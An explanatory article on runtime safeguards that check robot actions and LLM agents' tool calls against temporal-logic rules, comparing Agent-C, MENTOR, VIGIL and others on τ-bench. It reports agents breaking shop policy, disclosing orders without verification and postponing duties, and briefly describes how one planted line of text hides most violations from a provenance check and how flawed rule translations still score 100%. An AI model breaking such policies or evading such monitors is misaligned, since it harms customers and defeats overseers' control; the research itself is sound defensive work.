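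Suppose a robot faces a charger 8 meters away, or 40 forward steps, and has 41 steps left. If it moves forward, it will need 39 more steps and have 40 left. If it moves back, it will need 41 and have only 40, so the program blocks that move. This check resembles the distance check in ABS, but it uses a simulation instead of the shortest path in an automaton.

The method guarantees that the robot satisfies the formula if the simulation matches reality and the second policy can satisfy the formula from the starting position. The guarantee holds at every step because each accepted action leaves a path that the second policy can complete. If the simulation is wrong and no action passes the check, the robot follows the second policy anyway, without a guarantee.

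In the main test, the robot had to find a laptop, visit three regions within 180 steps and avoid two others. The original policies never satisfied the formula. With the method, each of six combinations of main and second policy satisfied it in all 200 runs. These runs used a single house layout, so they provide little evidence about how the method would perform in other homes.

The effect on the main task depended on both policies. SPOC's success at finding the laptop fell from 81.5% to 71.5% with one second policy and to 59.0% with another. Flare's success fell from 100% to 99.0% and 95.5%. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that the second policy that lowered success more could satisfy the formula from fewer situations. The check rejects an action whenever the second policy would fail after it, even if a better policy would succeed.

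*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) uses an automaton to track progress toward goals and a learned model to predict which propositions each candidate sequence of actions will make true. If the user first names a region to avoid when giving the instruction, the program adjusts the chosen sequence to increase its predicted robustness. The adjustment can increase robustness without making it positive, so it does not by itself guarantee compliance.

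### Safe actions that leave the task unfinished

An action can obey every safety rule and still leave the robot unable to complete its task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of RCD on picking up, finding and fetching objects. The adapted version reduced safety costs by 36% to 88%, but task success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points, a larger loss than Kapoor and colleagues found in most of their tests. It used different safety monitors and considered only a limited set of candidate actions, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

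Episodes also became shorter, which explains only part of the reduction: a robot that gives up early has less time to cause damage, but the cost per step fell too. When SafeVLA's task-optimized policy had to find objects, the adapted RCD lowered the average cost from 7.97 to 0.93 and the average episode length from 92 to 71 steps, so the cost per step fell from 0.086 to 0.013.

Nguyen and colleagues' ideal decoder would weight each action by the probability that the policy will then complete the task safely, much as Ctrl-G weights tokens by the probability of future compliance. Computing this probability is impractical while a robot is operating, so their actual decoder, VICS-G, uses rough indicators such as recent failed moves and intervenes only when the policy's choice triggers an alarm. VICS-G reduced costs by 2% to 58% and kept task success within 2.5 points of the original policy, but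 it does not guarantee safety.

They also tried simulating the future directly. The program did this at most once per episode, simulating four continuations for each of up to three actions and choosing the action most likely to lead to safe completion. On the fetching task, the share of episodes completed without a violation rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, an increase of four episodes out of 172.

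## First-order rules over the history of an AI agent's tool calls: Agent-C

SafeDec's robots choose from a short list of moves, but an AI agent that works through software has far more options because its actions can contain any name, number or date. The agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a database or issuing a refund. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments as text, other software executes the call, and the result goes back into the model's prompt. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each call before it is executed. It checks the call against rules about the whole history of calls. These rules quantify over data, as first-order rules about table rows do, and over time, as LTLf formulas do.

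### Identifiers that nobody can list in advance

Suppose an online shop lets its agent look up an order only after verifying the customer who owns it. A DFA for this rule would have to track which customers the agent has verified. If the agent has verified only Ann, it may look up her orders but not Ben's, so the DFA must be in a different state than if the agent had verified only Ben. If the agent can verify several customers in one conversation, the DFA needs a state for every possible set of them, as it does for required words that may appear in any order. New customers can register at any time, so no fixed number of states is enough. A DFA's alphabet must also be finite, but every new order number creates a new possible call.

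A DFA can still check part of a rule if ordinary code handles the identifiers. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, in which code stores values from earlier events and compares them with the fields of each new call. The automaton receives only the true-or-false results, so its alphabet stays finite. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches variables to an automaton. For example, a policy can allow a refund only to a sender and for an amount that an earlier call found in the transaction history. Both designs keep the unbounded data outside the finite set of states. Agent-C uses no automaton and expresses the whole rule in first-order logic.

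### Five forms of rule

For each call, Agent-C records the tool, its arguments, its output and the relevant contents of the shop's database just before the call. In the table, T(t) is the tool that the agent calls at step t, P and Q are tools, and φ and ψ are conditions.

| Rule | Requirement | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | Every call to P satisfies φ | ∀t (T(t) = P → φ(t)) |
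| Exists(P, φ) | Some call to P satisfies φ | ∃t (T(t) = P ∧ φ(t)) |
| Before(P, φ, Q, ψ) | A matching call to Q precedes every call to P that satisfies φ | ∀t (T(t) = P ∧ φ(t) → ∃s (s < t ∧ T(s) = Q ∧ ψ(s, t))) |
| After(P, φ, Q, ψ) | A matching call to Q follows every call to P that satisfies φ | ∀t (T(t) = P ∧ φ(t) → ∃s (s > t ∧ T(s) = Q ∧ ψ(s, t))) |
| Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ) | The agent calls P and later makes a matching call to Q | ∃t ∃s (t < s ∧ T(t) = P ∧ φ(t) ∧ T(s) = Q ∧ ψ(s, t)) |

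The condition ψ(s, t) can compare the two calls. "The agent must later close every file it opens" is an After rule in which P opens a file, Q closes one, and ψ requires the file names to match. This rule covers every file, whereas LTLf needs a separate copy of the formula for each file. "And", "or" and "not" combine rules into larger ones.

Before and Seq differ when the agent never calls the tools in question. The Before rule is then true because no call to P breaks it, but the Seq rule is false.

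If "verify" finds a customer by email address and "lookup" returns the details of an order, the shop's rule becomes

∀t (T(t) = lookup → ∃s (s < t ∧ T(s) = verify ∧ output(s) ≠ "user not found" ∧ owner(order(t)) = output(s)))

Here order(t) is the order number in the call, and owner(...) is a read-only query that looks up that order's customer in the database. The tools' developers supply these queries. Rules need them because the history of calls may not contain the relevant facts. For example, the shop's refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card, but the agent may never have made a call that returned the original payment method.

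### A conversation about two tea kettles

In one test, the agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a customer wanted to exchange two tea kettles. The shop also accepts a name and zip code as identification, so the rule included that alternative.

1. The model wrote a call to look up the customer's order. Agent-C parsed the text into a tool name and arguments.
2. Agent-C queried the database for the facts that the rule mentions, such as the owner of the order.
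3. It added the proposed call to the history and gave the result, together with the rules, to the SMT solver Z3. The solver had to determine whether any continuation of this history satisfies all the rules. None does, because the history contains no verification before the lookup and later calls cannot change that.
4. Agent-C discarded the call, so the shop's software never executed it.
5. In the next round, the model called the tool that finds a customer by name and zip code, and received the customer's identifier.
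6. When the model looked up the order again, the identifier matched the order's owner. The formula was now satisfiable, the lookup went ahead, and the agent completed the exchange.

Kamath and colleagues ran the same task with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge each call against the written policy. The agent looked up the order without verifying the customer and disclosed the order's details.

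Because the solver checks possible continuations, Agent-C also rejects a call that breaks no rule yet but makes it impossible to satisfy all the rules later, such as archiving a file that the agent still has to close. Agent-C's formula does not limit the number of future steps, unlike the distance check in ABS.

### Open and closed models

Agent-C can interrupt an open-weight model while it writes a tool call. The model first generates the tool name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text instead of a number, Agent-C discards only that argument and lets the model generate it again. Once the call is complete, the solver checks it against the rules. If the check fails, Agent-C returns to the point before the tool name.

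Providers of closed models do not expose the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so Agent-C cannot control these models' generation this closely. Instead, it waits for the complete reply, checks the tool call and, if necessary, prompts the model again with the entire conversation.

The guarantee is the same in both cases because the solver checks each complete call before the software executes it. But when Kamath and colleagues switched Qwen3-8B to the method for closed models on the shop tasks, the average output per model invocation rose from 359 to 600 tokens, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 42.1% to 36.5%.

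### Results on τ-bench

The experiments use τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark with 115 customer service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. Another language model simulates the customer. Each business has a written policy, which the researchers translated into Agent-C rules. They also tested AgentSpec, which checks calls against hand-written rules triggered by particular events.

The first figure in each table cell is conformance, the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the policy. The second is task success, which counts only tasks the agent completed while following the policy. All the models date from 2025.

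| Model | Safeguard | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 23.5 / 11.3 | 34.7 / 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaGuard | 69.2 / 7.2 | 65.8 / 16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | AgentSpec | 85.8 / 29.4 | 65.3 / 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent-C | 100 / 42.1 | 100 / 39.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7 / 25.5 | 35.3 / 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 / 9.6 | 69.4 / 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 / 37.4 | 79.3 / 38.7 |
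| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 / 53.3 | 100 / 35.8 |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9 / 71.0 | 71.3 / 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 / 73.6 | 100 / 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0 / 76.5 | 70.0 / 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 / 80.5 | 100 / 43.5 |

Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C raised overall conformance with the policy from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Without a safeguard, both models followed the policy about 86% of the time on the table's shop and airline tasks combined. The overall starting figures are lower because they include 34 extra tasks in which the customer presses for something the policy forbids. On these extra tasks, the models carried out the forbidden request in 2% to 29% of cases without a safeguard, depending on the model and the business, and never with Agent-C.

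Reported task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Combining the shop and airline tasks in the table gives lower success rates, rising from about 66% to 69% and from about 61% to 64% respectively, but the gains are similar in size. These gains for the closed models are modest, and on the airline tasks they amount to one or two extra tasks out of 50.

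The open models gained much more. Without a safeguard, they broke the policy in most tasks, so none of those tasks could count as a success. Blocking the offending call gives the model another chance to complete the task properly. DynaGuard also blocked many calls, but it lowered the success of both Qwen models on the shop tasks. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on one measure, the success of Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks.

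The checks take time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a safeguard.

### When retries run out or the solver cannot decide

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a history can still satisfy the rules, it can still satisfy them after any call that Agent-C allows. They also prove that every session that ends normally satisfies all the rules. Neither theorem guarantees that the agent will finish its task.

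After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C inserts a harmless call that adds an error message to the model's prompt. The model can try something else at the next step. No rule restricts this call, so the history remains compliant, but the model may never find a call that both satisfies the rules and helps the customer.

The solver, Z3, can also fail by returning "unknown" or exceeding its two-minute limit. Agent-C's formulas combine quantifiers over steps with text and arithmetic, including multiplication, and no algorithm can decide every formula of this kind. Agent-C executes a call only if Z3 returns "satisfiable", so a difficult rule can block legitimate calls but cannot let a violation through.

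*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids quantifiers by grounding each rule over the events and objects in the agent's history so far. This domain grows as the agent works, but it is finite at every check. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The solver's answer is exact for the formula it receives, but a system can still miss violations or raise false alarms if it translates the policy or the agent's actions incorrectly.

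### Duties that remain open

Blocking an agent's tool calls can prevent forbidden actions but cannot make the agent perform required ones. For example, a rule might require the agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C lets the agent open a file because a later call could still close it. For the same reason, Agent-C lets the agent postpone closing the file at every later step, so the agent may never close it.

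Agent-C checks such duties when the model writes a final answer instead of making another tool call. It adds an end marker to the history and runs the solver again. If a file is still open, the session ends with an error and Agent-C withholds the answer. It does not make the model close the file, and it cannot undo the effects of earlier calls. The theorem still holds because it covers only sessions that end normally.

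An After rule also cannot refer to the output of a future call, so Agent-C can require the agent to request a refund later but cannot require the refund to succeed.

Other recent systems have similar limits. Tiffany and colleagues write that Sapien does not stop an agent from abandoning its task. ContrAgent and VIGIL evaluate unfinished duties when the session ends.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) steers the agent towards fulfilling its duties. Before the agent starts work, the system turns temporal rules into a game on a finite graph, in which the agent chooses calls and its environment chooses their results. The game shows which calls make compliance impossible and which bring the agent closer to fulfilling its duties. If the agent tries to finish too early, MENTOR blocks it and suggests a useful call.

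For example, a company's travel rules require the agent to check the distance before booking a trip. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so a check for Toronto to Chicago does not authorize a booking from Toronto to Montreal. If a booking fails, the duty to book the trip remains open, so these rules can depend on future results in a way that Agent-C's After rules cannot. An SMT solver handles separate constraints on arguments such as the travel class.

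The enforcement has a limit, however. In the main tests, MENTOR let the agent finish after 25 calls even if duties remained open. Anand and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent succeeded in all five runs, according to the benchmark's own compliance checker:

| Model | Retail, no safeguard | Retail, MENTOR | Airline, no safeguard | Airline, MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 40% | 34% | 61% |
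| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 26% | 55% | 64% |

These tasks come from an adapted version of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, so the figures are not comparable with those for Agent-C. Anand and colleagues write that they did not test Agent-C because its code was not available, although the Agent-C paper links to a code repository.

One task in the tests of AgentSpec and MENTOR shows how suggestions can help. The customer requested a business-class flight that the rules did not allow, so the agent had to book economy class. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. MENTOR suggested the same booking in economy class.

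Another approach is to check the agent's plan before the agent acts. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extracts required properties from the user's request, writes them in temporal logic and verifies that the plan satisfies them. This can show that a plan includes the call that closes a file, but the call may still fail when the agent makes it.

### Records that may be wrong

Agent-C's guarantee depends on accurate records, much as SafeDec's depends on an accurate map. If the database names the wrong owner for an order, the agent can satisfy the rule and still disclose the order to a stranger. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the data during a check. If a warehouse worker ships an order just after Agent-C confirms that it is pending, the agent may cancel an order that is already on its way.

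Some facts enter the history only because the agent reports them. For example, the shop's policy requires the customer's explicit approval before a cancellation or refund. The researchers added a tool that the agent calls to record this approval, and a Before rule requires a matching record before the agent acts. If the agent mistakes "I'll think about it" for approval and records it, the record satisfies the rule even though the customer never agreed.

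*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such rules depend on the available history. The study applied rules such as "an approval must precede every destructive action" to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a security benchmark. Five general rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Because the recordings contained no approvals, the rules flagged every action of a risky type and gave the same results as a list of risky actions would have.

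Rules that compare data across calls can do better, but only if the data are trustworthy. In one check on where data came from, an attacker could hide 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged by planting a single line of text in the history. Tying the data to the specific lookup that produced them prevented this without causing more false alarms.

### From a written policy to a formula

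Writing rules by hand takes expertise, so Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy into rules. With these rules, Qwen3-8B achieved 100% conformance and 42.1% task success, the same as with the hand-written ones.

The translations were not equivalent, however. The hand-written rule for opening a customer's profile requires the agent to have verified that same customer. Claude's version, as printed in the paper, requires only that the agent has verified somebody. On its own, it would let an agent verify Ann and then open Ben's profile. Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct and describe the longer one as containing extra checks.

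Those extra checks add almost nothing. For each of six tools, such as those for cancelling and returning orders, the rule includes a Before rule that requires the agent to open a customer's profile first. But it joins the six Before rules with "or", so only one of them has to be true. A Before rule is true if the agent never calls the tool it restricts, so leaving any one of the six tools unused is enough. An agent could cancel an order without opening a profile as long as it never called the tool for exchanges, for example. Joining the rules with "and" would have enforced all six.

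An agent can get a high conformance score despite such mistakes. If researchers judge a run by the same formulas that the solver enforces, the theorem guarantees a score of 100%, even if the formulas misstate the policy.

Sapien relies even more on automatic translation, because a language model writes a new policy for every request and no person reviews it. Tiffany and colleagues calculated which attacks the policies would permit if an attacker completely controlled the agent. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks.

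Natural language can also be ambiguous. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, discuss the instruction "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there". It might forbid visiting B before A, or it might only require a visit to A followed by a stay at B. The two readings give different LTLf formulas.

Saha and colleagues compared formulas from two language models, each run at two levels of randomness. All four formulas had the same meaning for 86.7% of robot instructions, which averaged nine words, but for only 25.0% of sections of Virginia's driving law, which averaged 273 words.

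Their system, NeuroStar, converts the candidate formulas into automata and finds traces that some accept and others reject. Language models judge whether each trace fits the text, and the system revises the formulas accordingly. To test the final formulas for the driving laws, the researchers took one of the shortest traces that each formula forbids and asked people whether it broke the law. For 89 of 106 laws, a majority agreed that it did. This test can show that a formula forbids legal behavior, but not that it permits illegal behavior.
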